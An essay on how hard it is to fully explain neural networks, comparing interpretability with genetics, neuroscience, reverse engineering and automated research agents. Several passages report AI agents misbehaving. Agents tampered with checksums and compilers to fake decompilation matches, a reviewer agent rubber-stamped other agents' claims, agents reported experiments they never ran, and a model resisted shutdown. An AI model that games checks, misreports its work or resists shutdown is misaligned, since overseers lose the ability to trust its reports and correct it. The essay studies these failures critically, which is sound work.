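An experiment in 1961 showed that it was wrong. Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei made an artificial message consisting only of the letter U, added it to the contents of broken bacterial cells, and got a chain made only of the amino acid phenylalanine. UUU, one of the four forbidden words, therefore stood for phenylalanine. Other researchers could now also make messages of their own and see which amino acids they produced. By 1966 a handful of laboratories had worked out what all 64 words meant.

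Early effort on the genetic code was clearly misdirected, and the solution came from a change of method. More theorists in 1957 would have produced more codes that were elegant but wrong. Once the method existed, the problem was easy because the table had only 64 entries, different laboratories could work on different ones, and the result applied to almost every living thing. A neural network has no known table of that kind, and researchers must check much of what they learn about one network again in the next.

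Vision research had a similar breakthrough. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats and getting little response to spots of light. Then a neuron fired vigorously as they moved a glass slide into the projector. It was responding to the faint shadow of the slide's edge, and only at one angle. By 1962 they had described several types of neuron and proposed how cells that detect edges could combine inputs from cells that detect spots. InceptionV1's early layers contain very similar detectors.

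Progress then slowed. In 2005, after more than four decades of research, Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that researchers understood 10 to 20% of this first visual area. They got this figure by combining the share of neurons that experiments had sampled fairly with the share of those neurons' activity that models could predict. Researchers had mostly studied the neurons with the clearest responses, and the models worked less well on natural scenes than on simple bars and edges. In artificial vision too, researchers understood the first layers quickly and then progressed much more slowly.

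Sequencing is the best example of a task that scaled with money. The Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion, and the work could be divided among any laboratories with the machines. Competition and new chemistry then reduced the cost of a genome from about $100 million in 2001 to around $1,000 within two decades. The cost of mapping a neuron is also falling, from $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. But money has advanced sequencing much faster than understanding, and *E. coli* still has unexplained genes even though its genome has been completely sequenced.

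### Pope's argument from brains

*The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (Pope, 2021) uses the brain as evidence that artificial neural networks should be easier to interpret. Pope imagines that aliens hand over AI systems, some as clever as a rat and others as clever as a person. Nobody can copy, pause or rerun them. Investigators have only 1960s technology and may insert at most ten electrodes into each system, with every electrode much larger than the circuits around it. Few people would expect the investigators to find a place where an electric current directly rewards the system.

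Yet James Olds and Peter Milner did exactly this in rats in 1953, and Robert Heath reported similar results in people ten years later. Later researchers reversibly switched off learned fear in mice, treated some cases of severe depression by stimulating the brain, and roughly reconstructed what people were seeing from their brain activity. Even fairly pessimistic studies of lie detection with brain scanners report about 75% accuracy, although Pope is very unsure about those studies.

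Evolution did not select brains for readability. Pope concludes that capable and readable designs must be easy to find, and that people who look for them should do better than evolution. He gives several reasons why understanding of neural networks lagged behind that of brains in 2021. More work had gone into brains, and machine-learning researchers often gave up before trying. The design of networks might also make them harder to read. Brains have sparse connections, which favour concentrated representations, while some networks learn with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. If 10% of neurons are off at any moment, a concept stored in one neuron disappears a tenth of the time. Spreading it over three neurons reduces this to one time in a thousand (0.1³), but makes the concept harder for a researcher to find.

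Critics have questioned whether brains are a fair comparison for artificial neural networks. They argue that a brain has to survive blows, infections and parasites, so evolution may have given it redundant and roughly separated parts that a crude electrode can influence. A network trained only to perform well has no such need and might pack its computations together as tightly as possible. Pope replied that training also exposes networks to constant random disturbance, and that easily activated reward centres are a poor defence against a parasite. Both replies have some force, but neither establishes how much of the brain's readability comes from pressures that networks don't face.

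A more serious objection is that being able to control a system coarsely doesn't explain how it works. Olds and Milner found the rewarding spot partly by luck, because an electrode had missed its intended target. They could make a rat press a lever for hours without knowing how its brain computes the value of food. Even the name "reward centre" is doubtful, since later work by Kent Berridge and others suggests that such stimulation can make an animal want something without enjoying it. A nearly correct label may be good enough for an experiment on rats, but a safety check on a powerful AI system would need a more accurate one.

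Brain decoding is also easier because researchers can ask human volunteers to lie on cue and see what changes. It is less clear how to get a reliable sample of an AI system's lies, because a model told to say something false may be doing something quite different from one that is trying to deceive its users.

Work since 2021 supports the narrower part of Pope's argument. Researchers have made Claude claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge, suppressed a model's recognition that it was being tested, and translated activations into rough English. The first two are counterparts of stimulating a brain, and the third of decoding one. A few hundred people achieved all three within a few years, so coarse control and readout did lag in networks compared with brains mainly because hardly anyone had tried.

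The evidence on design is mixed. OpenAI's sparse models had much smaller circuits, as Pope would have predicted, but they needed far more computing power, whereas he had expected only a small loss. Cammarata's retrained vision model fits his prediction better. Nobody has fully explained a brain, so brains give no reason for optimism about fully explaining neural networks.

### What a network's investigators get for nothing

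Researchers who study an artificial neural network start with most of what worm and fly researchers lack. They know the exact strength of every connection. They can record every activation, run the same input a million times with identical results, and change any number in the network and then change it back. No chemicals carry signals outside the wiring. The network already runs on a computer, so they don't have to build a simulation, which worm modellers have been working on for 25 years.

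The lack of a worm simulation is therefore poor evidence that artificial neural networks can't be explained. Bacteria are a better guide, since biologists have their complete genomes and can remove any gene they choose. Three years after the smallest cell was created, the functions of about a fifth of its genes were still unclear. After decades of work by a very large field, a third of the genes in *E. coli* had no experimental evidence for their function. Biologists couldn't watch every molecule in these cells, whereas researchers can record everything a network computes, so the same amount of labour should explain more of a network with as many parts.

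However, networks have many more parts. Qwen3-32B has about ten times as many neurons as the male fly's brain and nerve cord. If checking a description of one of its neurons took a person as long as proofreading one of the fly's, checking them all would take about 420 researcher-years and produce only labels. Good access also can't make up for looking for the wrong thing, as neuroscientists found when they tried their methods on a microprocessor.

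## What did it take to reverse engineer machines and software?

Engineers and hobbyists have often managed to rebuild complicated machines and programs without the original plans. Some projects needed thousands of workers, while others needed a few people with spare time. All of them had a clear test of success, which was whether the copy worked like the original. That test can't show whether someone understands a neural network, because anyone with the file can copy it in minutes without learning how it works.

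### From a bomber to a video game

| Original | Size | People | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 bomber, copied as the Tu-4 | 105,000 parts | Thousands, including 1,000 draftsmen | Just under 2 years | About 850 bombers |
| MOS 6502 processor | 3,510 transistors traced, 1,018 inferred | A small team, hours not documented | Not documented | A simulator that runs the original games |
| Windows file sharing, copied as Samba | A family of network protocols | Volunteers and later paid developers, no reliable total | Since the early 1990s | A free server that Windows computers accept |
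| *Super Mario 64* | One complete game | Volunteers, hours not documented | Not documented | Source code that compiles to the original |
| *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* | One complete game | One developer, some helpers and AI agents | 3 months | 83% of functions identical to the original |

Of these cases, only the bomber has anything like a record of the labour involved. In 1944 three American B-29s made emergency landings at Vladivostok, and the Soviet Union kept them. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R.* describes how Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to produce an exact copy. Tupolev's team took one aircraft apart, kept another on the ground for reference and flew the third. A thousand draftsmen made 40,000 drawings, and more than 900 factories and institutes worked on the parts. The first Tu-4 flew in May 1947.

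According to CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, the design work took one year. If all the draftsmen worked for that year, the drawings alone took 1,000 researcher-years, about as many as people have ever spent on interpretability. That is 45 hours per drawing, the same as the lower estimate for each curve detector in InceptionV1. The true figure may be much higher, because people on the project worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week.

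The large amount of labour helped because the job could be divided. Each part had dimensions that could be measured, and a factory could copy an altimeter without knowing how the landing gear worked. Stalin insisted on an exact copy because a change in one place would have forced changes elsewhere.

Even so, the engineers couldn't copy everything blindly. The B-29's aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch thick (1.5875 millimetres), a size Soviet mills couldn't produce. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) explains that engineers had to work out how strong each aluminium part needed to be before choosing a thicker or thinner sheet. They also fitted a Soviet engine, which was possible because Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years. Soviet factories couldn't make the huge tyres, so agents bought some abroad as war surplus. The finished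 bomber weighed only about 1% more than the original.

Reverse engineering the 6502 processor took far fewer people. A small team at MOS Technology designed the chip in the 1970s, and it ran the Apple I and Atari's games console. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how the Visual6502 project dissolved the casing in hot sulphuric acid and took 72 photographs of the silicon through microscopes. The team then used software and manual work to trace the wires and transistors. One layer of the chip didn't show up in the photographs, so the team inferred the 1,018 transistors that depended on it from the rest of the circuit. The resulting wiring diagram was accurate enough for a simulator to run *Donkey Kong*.

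Samba's developers reverse engineered file-sharing software without ever looking inside it. In the early 1990s Andrew Tridgell, an Australian doctoral student, watched the messages that computers exchanged when they shared files, and wrote a program that gave the same replies. He later compared the method to learning French by sitting in a café and noticing what arrives after each order. The developers also sent a server every possible command to find out which ones it recognised, and sent the same random requests to Windows and to Samba to look for differences. In 2007, after a European competition case, Microsoft gave them access to its documentation. Their server reproduces what Windows does on the network, but one can learn little from it about how Microsoft's code does this.

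To reverse engineer *Super Mario 64*, volunteers had to work backwards from the program itself. Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into the machine code that a processor runs, discarding most names and all comments. In matching decompilation, volunteers write new C code until the original compiler turns it into the same bytes as the game they bought. GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* lists *Super Mario 64* among the games that volunteers have completely matched.

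The volunteers can replace one function (a short, self-contained piece of the program) at a time and leave the rest as machine code. After each replacement, the game still runs and they can see at once whether the new function is right. Even with this advantage, a moderately large game used to take several people years, according to the administrator of the tracking site decomp.dev.

### AI agents take over decompilation

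The work became much faster between 2025 and 2026. Chris Lewis was decompiling the Nintendo 64 game *Snowboard Kids 2*, and in 2025 he at first used AI agents only as research assistants. In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, he judged that the agents were a long way from doing the job alone. Late that year he let Claude work unattended in a loop, and made more progress in three weeks than in the previous three months.

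The matched share of the game rose quickly from about 25% to 58%. Lewis then had Claude prioritize functions similar to ones it had already matched, and the share reached about 75%. After that, progress nearly stopped. *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* reports that 157 functions remained in early January 2026 and 124 some time later. Claude gave up on most functions longer than 1,000 instructions. But for months, neither Claude nor Lewis could match one function of just 86 instructions, which calculates an inverse square root.

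Newer models have since made much of this work easier. Zhang (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, describes a test built from 19 private programs, which experts spent over 5,000 hours writing so that no AI model could have seen the source code. In August, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully solved 31.5% of the resulting puzzles. Popular AI (2026), in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries*, quotes a later OpenAI result of 88% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two sets of tests must have differed, but the improvement within OpenAI's tests was still large.

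*Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that decomp.dev closed in October because AI had broken the community around decompilation. People were taking volunteers' unfinished projects and completing them with AI. Some other groups have also given up, according to *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026).

These headlines exaggerate how much AI did alone. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* points out that many of the finished games relied on five or six years of volunteer work. It also explains that agents do so well here mainly because they can use byte-for-byte matching to check their work without a person's help.

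*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes an attempt to rebuild *Modern Warfare 2* without such a check. Four agents decompiled about 80% of the game in a month. The rebuilt game started, displayed its menu and loaded maps. Its code was very readable, but the agents had invented some logic, left out other parts, and replaced simple memory lookups with far slower ones. One of the four was supposed to review the others' work, but it tended to accept whatever justification they had written in their comments.

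Heumann then added an automatic comparison with the original. By October, the agents had written 99% of the game's functions, and 83% of all functions matched byte for byte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*. Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or at least $200,000 without them.

The agents first tried to cheat the new check, which seems to be common. When Claude couldn't match a function in *Snowboard Kids 2*, it changed the stored checksum that Lewis used for comparison, and an agent working on the Game Boy Advance game *Klonoa* altered the compiler. So an automatic check helps only if the agents can't tamper with it.

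A description of a neuron can be as readable as the code from the first month of Heumann's project and just as wrong. A second AI model that reads the description may accept it for the same reasons as the first. Tests that use the description to predict something, such as restoring a removed neuron's activations, are closer to Heumann's later comparison.

### A processor studied like a brain

Jonas and Kording used the Visual6502 simulator to test the methods of neuroscience on a processor that people already understand. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out. Registers hold the numbers it is working on, and an arithmetic unit adds them using adders built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Electrical engineering students learn this hierarchy, and a successful method should have recovered at least some of it.

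Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as if they were an animal's behaviours. They could record every transistor at once, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They then applied standard techniques.

| Technique | What it seemed to show | What is true of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | All are physically the same type and differ only in how they are wired |
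| Disabling one transistor at a time | Some transistors matter for only one game | They perform general functions, such as addition |
| Comparing a transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors are tuned to brightness | The examples studied aren't directly involved in setting it |
| Correlating transistors with one another | Pairs are nearly independent, but large groups are not | Very simple interactions produce this pattern |
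| Averaging the activity in each region | Rhythms similar to those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past helps predict another's future | A map of which regions influence which | Some links are real, but others are missing or false |
| Summarising all activity as six patterns | Patterns that follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals exist, but they don't explain how the chip processes instructions |

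In the second experiment, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether each game still displayed its first picture. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, while 1,560 were necessary for all three games and another 186 were necessary for only one. The last result is especially easy to misread, because a researcher might conclude that some transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*.

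Suppose that damage to one transistor spoils only sums of 128 or more. If *Donkey Kong* calculates such a sum while starting up and the other two games don't, only *Donkey Kong* will fail. It would be a mistake to conclude that the transistor is specific to *Donkey Kong*, because it is part of an adder and a fourth game might need it as well.

The brightness result was misleading for a different reason. A transistor that switches more often during a stage of the game with a bright screen will correlate with brightness even if it has no direct role in choosing the colour of a pixel. In the test of influence between regions, the method correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in *Donkey Kong* it wrongly linked two parts of the decoder that work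 independently.

None of the techniques searched for a hierarchy, and a game uses so many parts of the chip at once that their functions are hard to separate. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have revealed more if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could have looked for one.

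Jonas and Kording used basic versions of each technique on ten seconds of each game. A determined team would have designed better experiments, so the study doesn't prove that outsiders could never work out how a processor functions. But Jonas and Kording had perfect recordings and a complete wiring diagram, so a lack of data can't explain their failure. Their effort was misdirected, because ten times as many recordings of the same games would have produced cleaner versions of the same misleading results.

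Interpretability researchers use some of the same techniques, such as removing attention heads and labeling neurons by what makes them fire. Cammarata's tool was wrong about the Titanic neuron in much the same way as Jonas and Kording's brightness test was wrong about transistors, because it used only what came before the neuron fired. But interpretability researchers can also choose inputs that isolate one task, as Wang and colleagues did with sentences about Mary and John. This is close to the experiment Jonas and Kording wished they could run.

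### Lazebnik's radio

Jonas and Kording took their inspiration from *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), a joke with a serious purpose that imagines how biologists would repair a broken transistor radio. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time or shoot metal particles at the radios to see which damage stopped the music. One laboratory would discover that an aerial was the most important component, and another would claim the same for a different aerial. Somebody would later realise that one was for FM stations and the other for AM.

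All this work would produce a long and accurate catalogue of parts, but the catalogue might not help fix the broken radio. Every component could be in place, with one of them wrongly tuned. A wrongly tuned component looks just like a correctly tuned one, and nobody can tell what its setting should be without knowing how it works with the other components.

An engineer could repair the radio with far fewer experiments. Engineers draw circuits with standard symbols and give each component a value, so another engineer can calculate what the circuit will do. Biologists' diagrams often consist of labelled shapes and arrows. An arrow showing that A inhibits B is equally accurate whether A reduces B by 1% or 99%. With several such arrows in a loop, nobody can tell from the diagram whether the system will settle or oscillate.

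Lazebnik worked on apoptosis, the process by which cells destroy themselves. When he joined the field, researchers were finding new components almost every week, and he worried that they would discover everything before he could set up his laboratory. They kept finding components but did not understand the process well enough to repair it reliably. Lazebnik concluded that biology needed a formal language more than another list of parts.

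Neural networks already have a formal description at the lowest level, because the weights specify every calculation exactly. Researchers lack an equally precise language for the level above, where even "feature" has no fixed definition. An attribution graph that links a "Texas" feature to an "Austin" feature is more useful than a biologist's arrow because it includes the strength of the connection. But the labels can still mean more or less than what the network calculates.

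The radio and processor examples both suggest that a better method can matter more than extra labour, but they don't show how to find one. Engineers can read a circuit diagram because other engineers invented the components and agreed on the symbols, whereas a neural network is trained without any agreed set of components or symbols.

### Why trained networks are different

The B-29 and the 6502 had human designers, so investigators could assume that most parts had a purpose and try to work out what it was. Training also favours weights that improve the network's performance, and some of the results, such as the curve detectors, look as orderly as an engineer's design. But training does not select for mechanisms that are easy for people to understand, so it can leave a clumsy mechanism in place if it works, or mix two functions together.

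Engineers also divide systems into modules with few connections between them, so that different people can work on different modules. A network's layers and attention heads are modules only in a limited sense, because one computation may be spread over many of them, and when researchers remove one head, others may take over its function. It is also unknown whether brains have a hierarchy of modules like a processor's, according to Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*

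Researchers can replace one part of a network at a time, as volunteers do when they reverse engineer a game, but errors in the network replacements can compound. A game rebuilt from 600 functions that each match the original exactly will also match it. If a replacement for one layer keeps 98% of a network's performance, however, and the losses multiply, replacing 60 layers keeps only about 30% (0.98⁶⁰). So a method can look nearly finished on one layer and still be far from explaining a whole model.

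People who reverse engineer machines and software rely heavily on conventions they already know. Volunteers can often identify a game's compiler, and they recognise standard libraries shared by many games. Anybody who opens a processor knows to look for a clock and registers. Researchers have no comparable list of conventions for neural networks, but they are beginning to make one. For example, curve detectors appear in several vision models, and attention heads that copy names appear in language models. Each recurring mechanism should make the next network easier to understand, if new models keep using it.

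Tupolev's team had only three intact aircraft and had to sacrifice one, whereas interpretability researchers can rerun a network as often as they like. This gives them plenty of data to test an explanation, but they can automate the test only if the explanation makes definite predictions. A program can check whether a C function compiles to the right bytes, but the explanation "this neuron detects Colorado" doesn't specify how strongly the neuron should fire for a text about Denver.

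The clear end point of these projects is the hardest thing to carry over to interpretability. The Soviet Union wanted bombers, and once the Tu-4 flew, it didn't matter whether anybody could explain every choice Boeing's engineers had made. Someone who copies the weights of Qwen3-32B, about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, gets a model that behaves exactly like the original but learns nothing about how it works.

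Lewis warns in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* that even matched source code can be so awkward that it is hardly more useful than the machine code it replaced. The code then has to be tidied, its variables named and the purpose of each function written down. When Lewis's agents did this for *Snowboard Kids 2*, the work revealed a previously unknown cheat code in a game that had been on sale since 1999.

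## Would more researchers, money or AI labour change the outcome?

A larger effort would almost certainly produce more labelled neurons, more traced circuits and better monitors, because people can divide that work among themselves. It would be much less certain to produce a full explanation of a large model. A simple estimate for problems of unknown difficulty gives a 10% to 30% chance that doubling the field's total work so far would be enough. AI agents could add far more labour than hiring, but by late 2026 nobody had a reliable way to check their conclusions.

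### What extra effort usually buys

Mature fields tend to need more and more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) showed this by dividing the rate of progress in several fields by the number of researchers. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s, keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

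In the formula rate = effort^λ / difficulty, if effort rises 18-fold and the rate doesn't change, difficulty must have risen by a factor of 18^λ. That factor is 18 if λ is 1, but only about 4 if λ is 0.5. So we can't tell from the figures how much of the decline in progress per unit of effort came from ideas getting harder to find and how much came from researchers duplicating one another's work.

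A fall in research productivity like the one in chips would be too slow to explain the disappointing results of attempts to explain neural networks fully. Output per chip researcher fell by about 7% a year, or 30% over five years. The number of people reverse engineering neural networks probably rose more than sevenfold between 2020 and 2025, so even with the same decline, progress should have become about five times as fast. If it didn't, the easy results ran out much sooner than in chips, the newcomers hindered one another, or much of the work used methods that couldn't succeed.

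Fred Brooks, who managed a large software project at IBM in the 1960s, explained how adding people can slow a project down. The busiest people have to stop and teach the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of 10 has 45 pairs who might need to talk, while a team of 100 has 4,950. This matters less for a whole field than for one team, because groups that study different models seldom need to coordinate.

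Training is a more serious limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each experienced researcher can train four newcomers at a time, that training takes two years, and that half of the newcomers stay. The number of experienced researchers then triples every two years, and a tenfold increase takes a little over four years. Higher salaries might persuade more people to stay, but they wouldn't shorten the training much.

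### A problem of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows how much work a full explanation would take, even to within a factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested a way to reason about such cases in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He assumes that people will solve the problem when their total effort reaches some amount, D. If we are very unsure how large D is, we can treat every order of magnitude as equally likely, up to some ceiling C. D is then as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years as between 10,000 and 100,000.

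Suppose the field has already spent E researcher-years without success, so that D must lie between E and C. On a logarithmic scale, this range has a length of ln(C/E). Doubling the total effort from E to 2E covers ln 2 of that length, so

chance that doubling the effort solves the problem = ln 2 / ln(C/E)

For any other multiple k, the top line becomes ln k. In the table, E is 1,000 researcher-years, the rough estimate of the work done on interpretability so far.

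| Ceiling in researcher-years | Chance with 2 times the effort | With 10 times | With 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 15% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 million | 10% | 33% | 67% |
| 10 million | 7.5% | 25% | 50% |

From today, each doubling of total research effort adds the same chance of success but takes twice as many researcher-years as the one before. With a ceiling of a million researcher-years, the next one has about a 1 in 6,900 chance of solving the problem. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point therefore takes about 69 researcher-years, or $30 million at the midpoint of Anthropic's advertised salaries. That is cheap if full explanation is worth billions of dollars, but the calculation could be wrong in several ways.

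The answer depends heavily on the ceiling, which is a guess. Global Priorities Project also describes a version with no ceiling, the Pareto distribution, in which doubling the effort succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−α). That version requires guessing α instead. An α of 0.5 gives a 29% chance of success, and 0.15 gives 10%.

The problem may also be impossible to solve. If we think there is a 50% chance that it can be solved, we should halve every figure in the table. Failed attempts should also lower that chance. With a ceiling of a million, ten times the effort without success would lower it from 50% to 40%.

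Some of the work is also drudgery. Tracing 130 million connections in Qwen3-32B at five minutes each would take about 6,000 researcher-years. If a full explanation required people to do this by hand, doubling the field's past effort would have no chance of success, whatever the formula gives.

Another weakness is that the formula counts all effort equally. If only a tenth of the past work used a method that can succeed, E is 100 rather than 1,000, and another 100 researcher-years on that method would double it. So the estimate also depends on which methods the additional people would use.

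Finally, the threshold suits a goal that people either reach or don't. It fits full explanation reasonably well but doesn't fit monitoring, because a tool that catches even a few more problems is useful.

### What money can and can't buy

Computing power is the easiest thing to buy, and much of the field needs less of it than one might expect. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei encourages academics to join the field because they can study many parts of it without huge computers.

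Outsiders can often do interpretability research without access to the leading companies' models. Nanda told Wiblin that his team's investigation of why a model resisted shutdown needed nothing fancy, and that people outside the big laboratories could do similar work on open models. Outsiders mainly need access when they want to study a particular closed model.

The lack of an agreed test for explanations is a harder problem. Nanda gives the example of a well-known study in which David Bau's group edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get there, the model gave directions to Rome, which suggested that the researchers had changed the fact stored in the model. Later work showed that the edit had added a very strong new association without removing the old one. If somebody mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could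 answer "Rome".

More researchers might have caught this sooner, but only if someone paid them to check other people's results. Writing the tests needn't take long. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) spent about 30 hours designing and building each task in *TasteVal*, a set of tasks for AI researchers. At that rate, 25 tests for interpretability would take about 750 hours, less than half a researcher-year. Deciding what a good explanation should enable people to do is harder.

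Money can pay for more attempts at new ideas, but they may all address the same problems. Google DeepMind describes the study of reasoning models as extremely neglected. Most existing methods explain how a model calculates one token, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Each token is partly random and affects all the later ones, so researchers can't simply trace the calculation. Moving a few dozen people to this problem could matter more than hiring hundreds to work on the usual ones.

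Calendar time is the scarcest resource. In 2025 Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years. But he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He therefore wanted to limit exports of advanced chips to China, so that democracies could gain a one- or two-year lead and spend part of it on interpretability.

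A delay helps less if the models being studied keep changing. Google DeepMind thinks developers will probably move to models that reason in lists of numbers rather than words. Researchers would then need to replace some of today's most useful safety tools, no matter how many people helped build them.

### Research agents in interpretability

AI agents could increase the field's labour much faster than training people could. By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. If interpretability had the same ratio, and an agent's hour were as productive as a person's, the field would have seven times as much labour. Progress would then be seven times as fast if λ is 1, but only 2.6 times as fast if λ is 0.5.

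AI agents can already do parts of interpretability research. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of 131,072 features and asked them to find the feature that best matched a concept, such as Portuguese text. The agents wrote sample texts, measured which features became active, and submitted one feature. The team compared the agents' choices with features picked by experts, using texts that included confusing cases such as English sentences about Portuguese.

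The agents were good at finding features that respond to a concept, but worse at finding features that affect the model's behaviour. The best agent's features were more active on a text with the concept than on one without it about 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the experts' features. But when the team used the features to steer the model towards the concept, the best agent's features moved the model's answers by only 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 4, while the experts' moved them by 2.3. The agents also often misread their own measurements.

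*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates whole studies, with separate agents for proposing a hypothesis, running experiments, verifying the results and revising the study. In one test, the system received the main claims of 16 recent papers and had to design and run experiments on each claim without seeing the paper. Three human experts gave it 83% for experimental design and 92% for execution, though its overall score on safety topics was only 67%. These scores are encouraging, but all the claims came from finished papers. A system that tended to confirm any claim it was given might also score well, so a better test would include false claims.

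The system also found an attention head in Pythia-1B, a small open language model, that helps the model report what someone else wrongly believes. Switching this head off cut the model's accuracy on such questions from 86% to 34% but barely affected its predictions on ordinary text. Strengthening heads of this kind gave a net improvement of 15.3% in a model with 410 million parameters, but only 3.5% in one with 2.8 billion. The finding may therefore be of little practical use in a leading model.

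Agents can also improve other agents cheaply, though not necessarily by much. In *Pando* (2026), a coding agent spent about 25 hours and $600 trying 78 versions of another agent, which investigates how models make decisions. On types of decision not used during development, the final version was 80.6% accurate, compared with 79.2% for the better of two existing methods, a difference within the margin of error.

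Agents can investigate a model from outside, by writing prompts and comparing the answers, and it isn't clear that they benefit from looking inside it as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that current mechanistic tools have brought no clear gains to interpretability agents. These tools include activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. If this doesn't change, much of the new AI labour may go into studying behaviour rather than mechanisms.

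Agents have had more success on a related problem with clear measurements. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes how Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored close to the released model on those behaviours. This shows that agents can fix a behaviour they can measure without having to explain its cause.

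### Who checks the agents?

AI agents sometimes report work they haven't done. Chenhao Tan's talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes agents that claimed to have removed parts of a model and measured the effect, when their code showed they hadn't. Tan's team built another agent to check whether an agent's study followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether its findings extend to new cases. Tan concedes that nobody yet has the tools to evaluate the checking agents.

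The time people spend checking AI agents' work can cancel out the time the agents save. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and a person has to redo it whenever the agent fails. At that success rate, using the agent saves an average of 1.4 hours, minus the time spent checking. If checking whether a circuit is right takes two hours, it would be faster for people to find the circuit themselves.

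The average of 46% also hides large differences between tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed 75% of the difficult coding tasks that involved running models. Estimating a field's gain from the average requires knowing which kinds of task its researchers would hand over to AI agents.

In *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute proposed a way to avoid human checking. They would score an interpretability method by how much it helps predict a model's behaviour, such as how much each example in a prompt contributes to the model's success. One agent would develop the method on some tasks, and a second agent would apply it to tasks the first had never seen. The method would score highly if it let the second agent predict more accurately or with less computing power.

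Pfau and Irving expect about 25 tasks to be enough. They reject using an AI model as the judge because the agents would learn to exploit its biases instead of explaining the network. This limits what the plan can cover, so a method with excellent scores might still miss a model scheming towards a goal that takes far longer to pursue than any text used in the scoring covers.

Pfau and Irving estimated that agents would need to handle tasks that take people 40 to 1,000 hours, and gave a 66% chance that this would happen between 2027 and 2030. OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison. If agents now succeed about half the time on three-hour tasks, and this length doubles every 100 to 250 days, the range Pfau and Irving assumed, agents would reach 40 hours in late 2027 at the earliest and 1,000 hours in mid-2032 at the latest. Neither range is precise, because the tasks companies hand to agents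 may differ from research on new interpretability methods.

The case study also includes a guess about where such automated research would level off, assuming that agents do far better on the scoring tasks than people have.

| Where automated research levels off | Probability |
|---|---|
| Full translation of the network into a readable form | 5% |
| An explanation that recovers all but a tenfold difference in computing power | 35% |
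| Separate tools for separate tasks, with no general insight | 25% |
| Methods that study only behaviour do better | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

Even people who expected the field to be automated thought full explanation was unlikely to follow soon. The second outcome would still be a great improvement, because it would achieve for the whole network about what the best GPT-4 dictionary achieved when it replaced a single layer.

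The proposal depends on agents having a score to aim for, and interpretability researchers usually have no agreed score. Jaffe and Sherburn found some evidence that this matters. In their eight machine-learning tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's result with less than half the computing time for experiments. It also cost about $280 per attempt, compared with $9,100 for an expert. But when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, went from slightly more efficient than the experts to about half as efficient. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts had been able to use the score.

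The AI models also showed weak judgement. The strongest human experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. One leading model rarely repeated an experiment, which would be dangerous in interpretability, where plausible results are easy to find even in random networks.

The same study classified 540 submissions from AI models and found none with an invented component. This is weak evidence that agents can't have new ideas, because the human experts' submissions had no invented components either. The tasks may have been too short, or too easy to improve by combining known methods.

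### Would another researcher do more good elsewhere?

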